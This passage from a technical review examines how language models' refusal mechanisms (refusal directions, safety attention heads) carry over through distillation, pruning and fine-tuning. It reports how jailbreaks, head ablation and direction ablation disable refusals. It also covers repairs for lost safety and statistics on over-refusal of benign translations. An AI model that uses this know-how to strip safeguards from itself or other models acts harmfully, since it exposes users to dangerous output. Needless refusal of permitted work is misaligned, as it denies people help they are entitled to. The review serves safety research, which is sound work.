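Ref-Teacher is relevant to distillation into a base model because its student started with no refusals and learned them from outputs. But the teacher and student came from the same base model, and the study does not test whether matching their refusal directions would have helped.

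### What changes with a larger teacher

ProCon and RefusalGuard both use the model's own states from before training as the reference. The reference and the model being trained therefore share a refusal direction, a set of layers and a scale, and the penalty starts at zero. The model's later layers already produce refusals from the reference projections.

None of this holds for a pair such as Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B. The developer has to pair layers, extract two directions and standardise the projections. The loss starts above zero because the two models score prompts differently, so reducing it changes how the student responds. That could be useful if the teacher is better at recognising disguised requests. But if the teacher refuses less reliably than the student, as in the Qwen pair, matching its scores could make the student less safe.

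Equal scores also don't guarantee equal behaviour. Standardising gives the two sets of projections the same mean and spread, but it doesn't align the points at which the models start to refuse. In the worked example, the teacher gives the disguised request a score of 0.6. If the teacher refuses anything above 0.5 and the student refuses only above 0.8, the student will comply with the request even if it matches the teacher's score exactly. The output loss could correct this, but only if the training data includes harmful prompts that the teacher refuses.

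Matching only the refusal direction takes little compute. The developer can run the teacher over the safety prompts once and store one number per prompt for each layer, instead of the 3,584 numbers in a full hidden state of Gemma-2-9B.

For a student that already refuses, a reference copy looks like a better first choice than the larger teacher. A developer could add ProCon's penalty to the usual distillation loss almost unchanged, and evidence from fine-tuning suggests it would help, especially if the training data includes some harmful prompts. The larger teacher's scores add anything only where that teacher refuses more reliably than the student, and it is still unknown whether matching them would make the student more reliable.

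## Matching attention patterns and attention heads

Many heads and MLPs contribute to each hidden state, so a loss on hidden states doesn't control which of them produce the refusal signal. A developer who wants the student to refuse the same way the teacher does could match attention heads instead. An attention-pattern loss compares which tokens the heads attend to, while a head-output loss compares what the heads add to the hidden state. Matching the teacher perfectly on one doesn't guarantee a match on the other.

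### Attention patterns and head outputs

A head computes a value vector for each token, multiplies it by the token's attention weight and adds up the results. For three tokens, the output is

o = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃

Suppose the prompt is "Build a bomb", each word is one token, and the first entry of each vector is its component along the refusal direction. The table shows each token's attention weight times its value vector. A real head also multiplies the sum of these products by an output matrix, which this example leaves out.

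| Head | "Build" | "a" | "bomb" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.1 × (0, 1) | 0.1 × (0, 0) | 0.8 × (3, 1) | (2.4, 0.9) |
| Student A | 0.1 × (0, 1) | 0.1 × (0, 0) | 0.8 × (0, 1) | (0, 0.9) |
| Student B | 0.8 × (3, 1) | 0.1 × (0, 0) | 0.1 × (0, 1) | (2.4, 0.9) |

Student A has the teacher's attention pattern, so an attention-pattern loss, such as the KL divergence between the two sets of attention weights, is zero even though the student's head adds nothing along the refusal direction. Student B has the teacher's head output, so a head-output loss is zero, but its refusal signal comes from the word "Build". A token's value vector can't depend on later tokens, so "Build" has the same value vector in "Build a shed". With the same attention weights, the head would add just as much along the refusal direction for that harmless request. A head-output loss therefore needs harmless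 prompts that share words with the harmful ones.

### Why heads have no obvious counterparts

Both losses require a choice of which student head to compare with which teacher head. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads (1,024 in total), while Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers of 24 (672). Even with equal numbers, heads couldn't be paired by position, because their order within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads along with their weights leaves the model's computation unchanged.

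Attention patterns, like hidden states, can be compared token by token only if the teacher and student share a tokenizer. If the teacher splits a prompt into 12 tokens and the student into 10, their lists of attention weights have different lengths.

The exception is a student that starts as a partial copy of its teacher. DistilGPT2 has six layers, which its developers initialised from every other layer of the 12-layer GPT-2, and both models have 12 heads per layer. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared the two models' attention patterns on 1,000 short stories. The mean cosine similarity between matched heads was 0.894 when they paired layers by relative depth and 0.631 when they paired layers with the same index. Some same-index pairs were as low as 0.038. Because attention weights are never negative, even unrelated patterns tend to have a positive cosine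 similarity, so 0.631 is a weaker match than it sounds.

Similar attention patterns did not guarantee the same function, however. One test used sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". GPT-2 preferred the right name 94.8 per cent of the time and DistilGPT2 only 35.2 per cent, which is worse than guessing. GPT-2 relies on late "name mover" heads that attend to the right name. Some student heads had attention patterns that correlated with those of the name movers (0.44 to 0.78), yet none attended more to the right name than to the wrong one. An attention-pattern loss averaged over all tokens could likewise be low even if the student did not attend to the one token that mattered.

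DistilGPT2 retained a second ability much better. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a model should continue with a number above 32. DistilGPT2 did so 87.3 per cent of the time, compared with 94.0 per cent for GPT-2, and its head 1 in layer 4 closely reproduced the attention of GPT-2's head 1 in layer 9. Faumi and Sumanathilaka interpret this as the student moving the mechanism to fit its smaller number of layers. But they also pair these two layers by relative depth, and the head has the same number in both. The student may have inherited this head when its developers copied the teacher's layers, in which case the match is weak evidence of what distillation can transfer.

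Haskins and Adams, whose study of number sequences also used this pair, found similar changes in two other pairs: BERT with DistilBERT, and Llama-3.1-8B with a 4-billion-parameter student. Those students also relied more heavily on fewer components, some of which combined several functions. If refusal follows this pattern, a student distilled only on outputs would rely on fewer heads to refuse than its teacher does.

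### Pairing heads by their effect on a task

*Circuit Distillation* pairs heads according to how well each model performs without them. For every relevant student head s and teacher head t, the researchers replaced the head's output with its average and measured the model's accuracy on the task. They paired each student head with the teacher head that minimises

d(s, t) = |(P − P_s) − (P − P_t)|

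where P is the student's normal accuracy, P_s is its accuracy without head s, and P_t is the teacher's accuracy without head t. Because P cancels, d is just |P_t − P_s|. The rule therefore pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models equally accurate, even if the heads differ greatly in importance. Suppose the student normally scores 0.72 and the teacher 0.85. A student head whose removal lowers the score to 0.70 costs the student 0.02, while the teacher head paired with it costs the teacher 0.15. Two heads can also have the same effect on accuracy for different reasons.

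The paired heads' outputs may differ in length, so the method compares them indirectly. For a batch of prompts, it takes each head's output at the last token, subtracts the batch average, and makes a table of the dot products between every two prompts. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine between the student's table K and the teacher's table L:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

The full loss is

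L = L_task + λ · Σ (1 − CKA)

where the sum runs over the pairs of heads, L_task is cross-entropy on the teacher's answers, and λ is 0.5.

CKA ignores the scale and sign of the outputs, both of which would matter for refusal. Suppose a teacher head outputs a single number, 1 for each of two harmful prompts and −1 for each of two harmless ones. A student head that outputs −0.1 for the harmful prompts and 0.1 for the harmless ones has a CKA of 1 with the teacher head, although its signal is a tenth as strong and has the opposite sign. Only the task loss, or later changes to the student's weights, could turn that signal into refusals. A low CKA loss is therefore no evidence that the student has kept its projection gap.

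The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 teacher and students with 1 and 3 billion parameters. In entity tracking, the model reads which object is in which box and names the contents of one box. In the theory-of-mind task, it identifies what a character in a short story believes. Earlier research had identified the relevant heads for both tasks. The table gives accuracy. For the last four rows, training updated only the weights of the selected heads, which made up 11 to 15 per cent of the student's heads.

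| Training | Entity tracking, 1B | Entity tracking, 3B | Theory of mind, 1B | Theory of mind, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Soft targets, all weights | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Teacher's answers, selected heads | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| The same, with CKA on whole layers | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
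| The same, with CKA on paired heads | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| The same, with CKA on random pairs | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The paired-head loss beat the best form of output-only training by 1 to 4 points, though an appendix gives slightly different figures for a few results. It also beat matching whole layers by 2 to 5 points, although the difference for the 3B student on theory of mind was not statistically significant. Pairing heads at random left the students worse than before training, so a developer who chose the wrong pairs could make a student less capable.

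The students' heads also behaved more like the teacher's. In the 1B student, the researchers examined three heads that should attend to the correct object in entity tracking. These heads placed 0.37 of their attention on it before training, 0.44 after training on answers alone and 0.56 after training with the paired-head loss. The loss contains no attention weights, so it didn't directly reward this increase.

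The paper did not test refusal. Its method requires knowing which attention heads matter for the task, and the student must already be able to do the task to some degree. A chat model that has lost some of its refusals could meet the second condition, but a base model that never refuses could not, because its refusal rate would stay at zero whichever head the developer removed.

### Pooling attention across heads

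*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) introduces MISTILL, which compares where each model's most important heads attend as a group, without pairing individual heads. It makes this comparison only at the points where the teacher makes a decision. The task was to assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, writes its reasoning, then writes codes such as N18.9 one character at a time. Each code therefore involves several decisions at known tokens, such as the character that distinguishes it from a similar code mentioned earlier.

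Saha Roy ranked the heads by replacing each head's output with its average and measuring how much this reduced the model's preference for the token it had written. Subtracting the same measure at positions that involved no decision excluded heads that matter everywhere. For the choice between similar codes, replacing the outputs of the top eight of 1,600 heads removed 63 per cent of the teacher's preference, and copying these heads' outputs into a run on another patient's summary restored 69 per cent of it.

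MISTILL uses the top 40 heads in each model, with weights w_h that favour the more important ones. It also divides the text into spans that exist under both tokenizers, such as a sentence of the reasoning or a line in the list of codes. The pooled attention on span b is

A(b) = Σ_h w_h · (total attention of head h on the tokens in b)

Suppose two teacher heads put 0.8 and 0.4 of their attention on the user's request and the rest on a system prompt. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, their pooled attention on the request is 0.7. Three student heads put 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 of their attention on the request. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their pooled attention is 0.49. The KL divergence between (0.7, 0.3) and (0.49, 0.51) is about 0.09, and training can reduce it even though the teacher's heads and tokens don't correspond to the student's.

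At each decision, the added loss is

KL(A_T ‖ A_S) + (m_S c_S − m_T c_T)²

where m is the share of pooled attention on the text relevant to the decision and c is the share of the model's preference that the pooled heads contribute directly. The second term helps with the problem of Student A, which attended to the right token but contributed nothing to refusal. Its c would be zero, so the term would penalise it. MISTILL adds a tenth of this loss to ordinary distillation on the teacher's text and probabilities.

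Recovery, the main measure, is how far copying the student's own top 40 heads into another patient's summary restores the choice between similar codes. Micro-F1 measures the accuracy of the codes, with 1 as the best score. Precision is the number of bits per weight during training.

| Student and training | Precision | Recovery | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | – | 0.788 | 0.104 |
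| Qwen3-4B, output-only | 16 | 0.839 | 0.143 |
| Qwen3-4B, MISTILL | 16 | 0.872 | 0.149 |
| Qwen3-4B, output-only | 32 | 0.859 | 0.187 |
| Qwen3-4B, MISTILL | 32 | 0.852 | 0.165 |
| Qwen3-4B, MISTILL, a tenth of the weight | 32 | 0.894 | 0.176 |
| SmolLM3-3B, none | – | 0.416 | 0.003 |
| SmolLM3-3B, output-only | 16 | 0.476 | 0.055 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MISTILL | 16 | 0.771 | 0.046 |
| SmolLM3-3B, output-only | 32 | 0.532 | 0.130 |

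MISTILL greatly increased recovery in SmolLM3-3B, which is from a different model family than the teacher, and slightly increased it in Qwen3-4B. It did not detectably improve the codes. At 32-bit precision, Qwen3-4B was significantly less accurate with the original loss weight than with output-only training, but a tenth of that weight made no detectable difference. SmolLM3-3B had the largest gain in recovery but could barely do the task. In 16-bit training with MISTILL, only 29 per cent of its answers were in a readable format.

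Removing parts of the method showed that the choice of positions was essential. When the loss supervised the student's top heads at random positions, recovery fell below that of the untrained student in both models. Using unselected teacher heads as the target eliminated the gain in SmolLM3-3B. The effect of the choice of student heads varied by model. Supervising the 40 heads that most opposed the decision worked at least as well as supervising the top 40 in SmolLM3-3B, but was harmful in Qwen3-4B.

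Saha Roy does not claim that MISTILL copies the teacher's algorithm. Trials on question answering and programming did not reproduce the advantage in recovery, and the paper does not test refusal. MISTILL could be adapted to refusal by applying the loss at the end of the chat template, where refusal becomes visible in the hidden states. The spans might be the system prompt, the parts of the request and the template. One test would be whether the student still attends to the harmful part of a request when a jailbreak surrounds it with other text.

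### Which heads produce refusal

Either approach would first require identifying the teacher's refusal heads. In an early experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, researchers copied the outputs of six heads from requests for harmful objects into requests for harmless ones. When they doubled the heads' contribution, the model refused to explain how to make a pie. Suppressing the same heads did not stop the model from refusing harmful requests, so the six heads could cause refusal but weren't necessary for it.

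Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, found heads on which refusal depends much more. They disabled each head either by flattening its attention, so that it gave every token so far the same weight, or by shrinking its value vectors, so that its output was close to zero. They scored the head by the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after disabling it. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes the score as the average drop in the probability of refusal, but the KL divergence would also rise if the model still refused in different words.

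Behavioural tests confirmed that the high-scoring heads matter. Flattening the attention of the single highest-scoring head for each request raised Llama-2-7b-chat's average ASR from 4 to 64 per cent. The same change raised the ASR of Vicuna-7B, another chat model built on Llama 2, from 27 to 55 per cent. When the researchers instead chose one head for a whole dataset, Llama-2's ASR reached 72 per cent. They also report that disabling safety heads has little effect on helpfulness.

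Flattening a head's attention consistently harmed safety more than shrinking its output did. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that the heads mainly extract safety-related information from the prompt, which would favour matching attention patterns. But in the "Build a bomb" example, equal weights would still leave the teacher's head writing 1 along the refusal direction, while shrinking the values would leave nearly zero. If flattening still does more damage in a real model, the averaged output may be interfering with later layers.

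Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked heads by what they write. For a head output O_h at the last token of a harmful prompt, the score is

|O_h · r| / ‖r‖

which is the size of the output's projection on the refusal direction. The measure resembles the one that Arditi and colleagues used on Qwen 1.8B, except that it ignores the sign, so a head that pushes against refusal can rank as highly as one that supports it. On 50 harmful prompts, disabling even a moderate number of the top heads greatly increased harmful answers in Llama-2, Llama-3, Qwen and Qwen2 models. With 50 of its 1,024 heads disabled, for example, Llama-3 8B gave instructions for poisoning food.

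Huang and colleagues found these heads mostly in the middle and later layers, but they report that Zhou and colleagues found them mainly in early layers. Both findings may be right, since early heads could detect harmful content in the prompt and later heads could turn that information into a signal along the refusal direction. A loss that covered only one group might transfer only part of the mechanism.

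Zhou and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned from the same base model share some of their safety heads. This helps when the teacher is a reference copy of the student, because the developer can compare heads directly. The finding doesn't show that heads correspond between models of different sizes, which have different base models.

### Copying a fragile mechanism

If a teacher's refusals depend on a few attention heads, a student that closely copies those heads may have refusals that are just as easy to disable. Jailbreaks seem to exploit this dependence. Huang and colleagues found that several kinds of jailbreak reduced the combined score of the top eight heads in Llama-2, and that different attacks bypassed different heads.

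They therefore trained models to spread refusal over more heads. Their method, attention head dropout, switches off each head with a probability of one half during fine-tuning on safety data and doubles the output of the rest. The model can't learn to rely on a particular head because that head is often off. The safety data consisted of 256 harmful instructions, and the researchers mixed in ordinary instructions, for which they left all heads on. Both kinds of instructions were paired with the model's own responses. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers under four jailbreak attacks, before and after this training.

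| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 38 → 0.7 | 71 → 0 | 80 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 74 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Qwen 7B | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 81 → 0 | 100 → 2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100 → 0.7 | 100 → 21 | 75 → 8 | 100 → 4 |

Harmful answers also increased much more slowly as the researchers disabled more heads. Over-refusal barely changed, rising by two points in Llama-2 and falling slightly in the other models. No score on seven capability benchmarks fell by more than 2.5 points. However, the main comparison is with the original models rather than with models given the same fine-tuning without dropout, so some of the resistance to jailbreaks may come from the extra safety training.

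This result suggests two ways to avoid copying a fragile mechanism. The developer could apply head dropout to the teacher before distillation, so that there are more refusal heads to match. Or the developer could apply head dropout to the student while distilling refusals through outputs alone, which would avoid the need to match heads. The experiments described here did not include either approach.

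High recovery, MISTILL's measure of success, would also mean something different for refusal. In clinical coding, it is desirable because an auditor can trace a decision to 40 heads. For refusal, it would mean that a small group of heads is enough to produce the behaviour, which would make refusals easier to inspect but possibly also easier to remove. Recovery doesn't show whether other heads could take over if those heads failed, so a test of the student should also disable its top heads and measure the ASR.

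### Heads that suppress refusal

A teacher can also contain heads that suppress refusal. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, including Qwen and Llama students that DeepSeek distilled from R1. They trained a linear classifier on last-layer hidden states to predict refusal and applied it at every token of the reasoning. In the less safe models, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the reasoning and stayed high, then dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that end it. Safer models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

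The researchers then passed each head's output through the classifier separately and found a small set of heads, mostly in deeper layers, that strongly lowered the refusal score. The distilled Llama 8B and Qwen 7B models initially had ASRs of 32.0 and 31.2 per cent on JailbreakBench. Removing the most suppressive 3 per cent of heads brought the ASR below 10 per cent.

But the classifier may have learned to recognise harmful subjects rather than an intention to refuse, because its examples of refusal came from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and its examples of compliance came from ordinary conversations. If so, the high scores during the reasoning might show only that the model was discussing a harmful subject. The fall in ASR is stronger evidence that the heads matter, since it concerns the model's answers. However, Yin and colleagues warn that removing heads may harm other abilities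 and that removing too many can make the output collapse.

A faithful copy of such a model's attention would include the suppression heads. Ranking heads by their influence on the answer wouldn't exclude them, because on a harmful prompt that the teacher answers, the most influential heads may be the ones that prevent refusal. A developer could restrict the matching loss to prompts that the teacher refuses, or rank heads by their signed contribution to refusal and keep only those that support it.

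Repairing the teacher first may be simpler. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the two distilled models on 700 of about 40,000 safety examples, choosing those with the largest drops in refusal score. The ASR on JailbreakBench fell to 5.0 per cent for the Llama model and 3.0 for the Qwen model, while scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by a point or less.

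## Whether preserved refusal geometry means preserved refusal

Every matching loss described so far rests on the assumption that a student which keeps a reference model's refusal geometry will keep refusing. Budathoki and colleagues' plain-text Llama student is evidence against this, because its HarmBench ASR more than doubled while its refusal direction hardly moved. And if a model can go on refusing after its refusal direction has turned a long way, then preventing the turn may achieve little. Compression offers a test, since it changes a model's weights without training it on anything new.

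### Refusal directions in compressed Llama models

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, compressed the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B by quantization and by pruning. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and they used two 8-bit methods, LLM.int8() and AWQ. They pruned by setting half of the weights to zero, and used two methods to choose which ones. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda scores each weight as SafeReAct does, multiplying its size by the strength of its usual input, and removes the lowest-scoring weights. Wanda measures these inputs on calibration texts, so the choice of texts affects which weights it removes. They used either Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions from which they had removed safety-related ones, or Align, which pairs harmful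 AdvBench requests with Llama-2's refusals.

They then repeated Arditi and colleagues' procedure on each compressed model. Ablating the direction extracted from each model greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in every case, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Refusal therefore still depended on a single direction after compression.

In the quantized models, this was almost exactly the original direction, with cosines of 0.990 to 0.996. In the pruned models, the cosines ranged from 0.337 to 0.902. The table lists the cosines with the attack success rates on 100 AdvBench requests. "Bare request" means the request without the chat template. The sampling attacks vary how the model picks tokens, with five samples per request. The suffix attack appends optimised strings.

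| Model | Cosine with original direction | Bare request ASR (%) | Sampling ASR, no template (%) | Sampling ASR, template (%) | Suffix ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, original | – | 16 | 27.0 | 0.6 | 9 |
| Llama-2, Wanda on Align | 0.351 | 17 | 26.0 | 0 | 13 |
| Llama-2, Wanda on Alpaca | 0.539 | 17 | 31.6 | 2.2 | 24 |
| Llama-2, magnitude | 0.337 | 60 | 49.6 | 1.0 | 35 |
| Llama-3, original | – | 1 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 1 |
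| Llama-3, Wanda on Align | 0.732 | 1 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 4 |
| Llama-3, Wanda on Alpaca | 0.902 | 4 | 12.0 | 11.2 | 13 |

Earlier research found that quantized models keep most of their safety and pruned models lose some of it. Chhabra and Khalili attribute this to the change in the refusal direction.

### Whether the turned direction explains the lost safety

Their own figures don't support this well. Llama-2 pruned on Align has a cosine of only 0.351, yet it complied with 17 of 100 bare requests, against 16 for the original model. The magnitude-pruned version's direction turned by almost the same amount, but it complied with 60. In Llama-3, the version with a cosine of 0.902 had a higher ASR on all four tests than the version with 0.732. Of the two Wanda models in each family, the one whose direction stayed closer to the original was, if anything, less safe.

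The calibration texts explain this pattern better. With Align, Wanda keeps the weights that are active when the model refuses AdvBench requests, and the safety test uses other AdvBench requests. Calibrating on Alpaca does not specifically protect those weights. The study gives no attack success rates for the quantized models, so they can't be used to settle the question.

The cosines are also hard to interpret because many of them compare directions from different places in the network. The original Llama-2 direction comes from layer 14 and the last token of the template. In all three pruned versions, the selected direction comes from a token four places earlier, and in two of them it comes from layer 12. The layer or token changed in every model with a cosine below 0.9, but neither changed in the quantized models or in the Llama-3 model with a cosine of 0.902.

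Hidden states at different tokens can represent different things, so two directions from the unpruned Llama-2 might also have a low cosine similarity if they came from these two places. Because the selection procedure keeps only the best-scoring candidate, a slight change in the scores could replace one candidate with another even if neither had moved much. Extracting both models' directions at layer 14 and the last token would show how far the original direction had turned, but Chhabra and Khalili don't report this comparison.

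The ablation test doesn't answer the question either, because it removed each pruned model's own new direction. This shows that the model has a refusal direction, but not whether it still uses the original one. Ablating the original direction in the pruned model would have tested that.

Chhabra and Khalili counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot" or the word "unethical", and as a successful attack otherwise, so their attack success rates count incoherent text as compliance. This matters most for the magnitude-pruned Llama-2, which scored 48 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, compared with 54 and 55.5 per cent for the two Wanda versions. Some of its 60 "successful attacks" may be incoherent answers.

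### Strengthening the original direction

Chhabra and Khalili also proposed a repair called AIRD (Artificially Inducing Refusal Direction). It edits the two matrices through which one layer's attention block and MLP write to the hidden state. For each matrix W, the new weights are

W′ = W + α r rᵀ W

where r is the original model's refusal direction. They set α to 0.02 for attention and 0.01 for the MLP. The edit involves no training and takes less than ten seconds.

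If the old matrix outputs u, the new one outputs u + α r (r · u), so AIRD multiplies the layer's output along r by 1 + α‖r‖². If r has length one, the attention block writes 2 per cent more along the direction. If r is the raw difference between the averages, as in the earlier toy example where r = (3, 4) and ‖r‖² = 25, the same α gives an increase of 50 per cent. The paper's notation suggests the raw vector, but its length isn't given, so the strength of the edit is unknown.

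The next table shows the relative change in ASR after AIRD, in per cent.

| Pruned model | Bare request | Sampling, no template | Sampling, template | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Wanda on Align | −41 | −14 | 0 | −15 |
| Llama-2, Wanda on Alpaca | −17 | −12.5 | −10 | −41 |
| Llama-2, magnitude | −20 | +2.4 | −40 | −14.2 |
| Llama-3, Wanda on Align | −18.4 | 0 | −22.3 | 0 |
| Llama-3, Wanda on Alpaca | −33.3 | −17.9 | −10.7 | −16.6 |

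These percentages make the effect look larger than it is. The 41 per cent reduction on bare requests means the model complied with about 10 requests instead of 17. The magnitude-pruned model went from 60 to 48, still three times the original model's rate. Two of the Llama-3 reductions, 18.4 and 33.3 per cent, are puzzling because the models started at 1 and 4 successful attacks out of 100, so neither reduction corresponds to a whole number of answers. AIRD changed no score by more than two points on five general benchmarks, including HellaSwag. Chhabra and Khalili didn't test whether AIRD increased over-refusal.

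AIRD reduced compliance without restoring the original geometry. Each model's extracted refusal direction after the edit had a cosine of at least 0.991 with its direction before the edit. In Llama-2 pruned on Align, the refusal direction was about 69 degrees from the original model's, and AIRD turned it by only about 5 degrees. Pruning had barely reduced that model's safety on bare requests, and AIRD lowered its ASR below the original model's. The edit seems to have strengthened refusal in general rather than reversed the damage from pruning.

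The results suggest that the pruned models still respond to the original direction, though the study did not strengthen a random direction as a control. If they do, low cosine similarity between extracted directions is weak evidence that a student has stopped using its old mechanism.

### Putting the direction back after fine-tuning

A later study with the same first author, *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tested which direction to strengthen and at which layer. It applied AIRD's formula to a Llama-2 chat model fine-tuned on medical data. The refusal direction came from layer 14 before fine-tuning and layer 13 afterwards. The researchers tried the original direction, the fine-tuned model's direction and the difference between the two, each at both layers.

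| Direction strengthened | Layer | GCG ASR (%) | Sampling ASR, no template (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31 | 18.4 |
| Original | 13 | 4 | 10.8 |
| Original | 14 | 20 | 11.6 |
| Fine-tuned | 13 | 25 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 14 | 27 | 18.6 |
| Difference | 13 | 4 | 13.6 |
| Difference | 14 | 18 | 14.4 |

The original direction worked better than the fine-tuned model's own, and it worked best at the layer where the new direction appeared. This supports penalties such as ProCon's and RefusalGuard's, which hold a model to its original direction, but it gives less support to a loss applied only at the original layer.

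However, the difference between the directions did as well as the original direction against GCG, although it raised the success rates of two other attacks by more than the original did. The study did not test a random direction. It is again unclear whether the vectors have length one. If they don't, the original direction may have worked better partly because it was longer.

The researchers compared the two models at layer 13 to find the cause. Harmful and harmless prompts had become harder to tell apart along every direction they tried, and the layer's output along both the original and the new direction was about a quarter smaller. Almost none of this drop came from changes to the layer's own weights. The layer was receiving a weaker signal from earlier layers, so the damage was in the layers before the one where the refusal direction appeared.

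The full method, SPECTRA, adds a filter so that the edit acts mainly on harmful prompts:

W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

Here Π keeps only the dimensions of the layer's output that are most active on harmful prompts. For Llama-2 it kept between half and three quarters of the 4,096 dimensions, so the filter isn't very narrow. GCG's success rate fell in all five fine-tuned Llama-2 and Gemma-2 models, to 6 per cent or less in three but only to 43 and 47 per cent in the legal and financial versions of Llama-2.

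The refusal rate on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions rose by at most 1.3 percentage points. General benchmark scores mostly changed little; the largest drop was 5 points, in the financial version of Gemma-2. Alpaca contains few harmless requests that look dangerous, so over-refusal on those remains untested. The researchers also tuned the strength of the edit separately for each model, so a developer distilling a new student would have to find a suitable setting first.

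### More than one refusal direction

Chat models also refuse requests that aren't harmful. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. The categories included hate speech, help with crime, unqualified professional advice, questions with missing information and requests that treat the model as human. In Gemma, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular.

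Adding any of the directions nevertheless had much the same effect. As the researchers increased the strength, the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, until most of the directions made them refuse nearly everything. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. With the direction for incomplete requests, the models said briefly that they were confused, while other directions produced moral objections or remarks about not being human.

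Ablation separated the directions much more clearly. The next table shows the share of previously refused requests, pooled across categories, that each model stopped refusing.

| Direction ablated | Qwen (%) | Llama-3 (%) | Gemma-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Crime | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Unqualified advice | 8.2 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
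| Mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

A direction extracted from a mixture of categories had by far the largest effect. The low figures for the general safety direction seem to conflict with the paper's statement that ablating it made refusals collapse on two families of safety requests. Joad and colleagues still have a plausible explanation for the overall pattern. Using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into a small number of active features, they found that the refusal categories shared a core of features and that each category also had some of its own.

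A loss on one refusal direction could miss damage to particular kinds of refusal. Suppose the direction comes from requests about crime and has a cosine of 0.5 with the direction for professional advice. If distillation shifts the advice prompts by 2 units along their own direction, their projection on the crime direction shifts by only 1, so the squared error is 1 instead of the 4 it would be along the advice direction. If the loss includes no advice prompts, it doesn't measure this shift at all. Extracting the direction from many categories of request and including prompts from all of them in the loss would help. Protecting several directions at once, as RefusalGuard can, might also help.

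Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, measured how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with one, two, three and five directions, and counted an intervention as successful only if the answer was also coherent. One direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests. Several distinct directions worked about equally well, which may be why a pruned model can have a very different extracted direction and still refuse.

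By contrast, when a prompt told the model to refuse every request, ablating the safety directions did little to stop the refusals. Ablating up to five directions extracted from pairs of refusing and helpful answers also had little effect, except where it made Qwen incoherent. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues took the safety directions from prompts but took the other directions from the last token of finished answers, by which point the model has already refused. Still, a student that matched its teacher on the safety direction could lose the ability to follow a company's instruction to decline certain subjects, and the distillation loss wouldn't reflect this.

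### The geometry of over-refusal

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, give reason to doubt that a projection loss guards against over-refusal, even though the loss also compares the student's scores with the teacher's on harmless prompts. They gave Llama-3.1-8B legitimate tasks involving sensitive text, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas, and compared the cases it refused with those it answered. At layer 17, the resulting over-refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.41 with the direction for refusing harmful requests. The over-refusal direction also varied by task. Hidden states in the middle layers grouped mainly by task, and a refused translation lay close to the translations the model had completed.

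Ablating the harmful-refusal direction reduced over-refusal from 55 to 25 per cent, but reduced correct refusals more, from 65 to 20 per cent. A method that adjusts the hidden states separately for each task eliminated the over-refusals and reduced correct refusals by less, from 65 to 30 per cent. The main dataset contained only 48 over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis, so the exact figures are uncertain.

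A distilled student could therefore match its teacher's scores along the harmful-refusal direction and still refuse far more translations than the teacher does. Its refusals would depend on a part of the hidden state that the loss does not constrain. Adding harmless prompts to the loss helps only to the extent that over-refusal shifts their hidden states along the one direction the loss measures.

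### Redundancy across heads and layers

Maskey and colleagues also looked for individual attention heads responsible for over-refusal. They took pairs of prompts, one refused and one answered, and copied a single head's output from the answered prompt into the refused one. The most influential heads reversed only 3 of 49 over-refusals, and none of the 15 heads tested reversed any of 10 refusals of harmful prompts. They take this to mean that refusal is spread over many components, but the test could also have missed the heads that matter. Zhou and colleagues found much larger effects from single heads in Llama-2, so how redundant refusal is probably depends on the model and the intervention.

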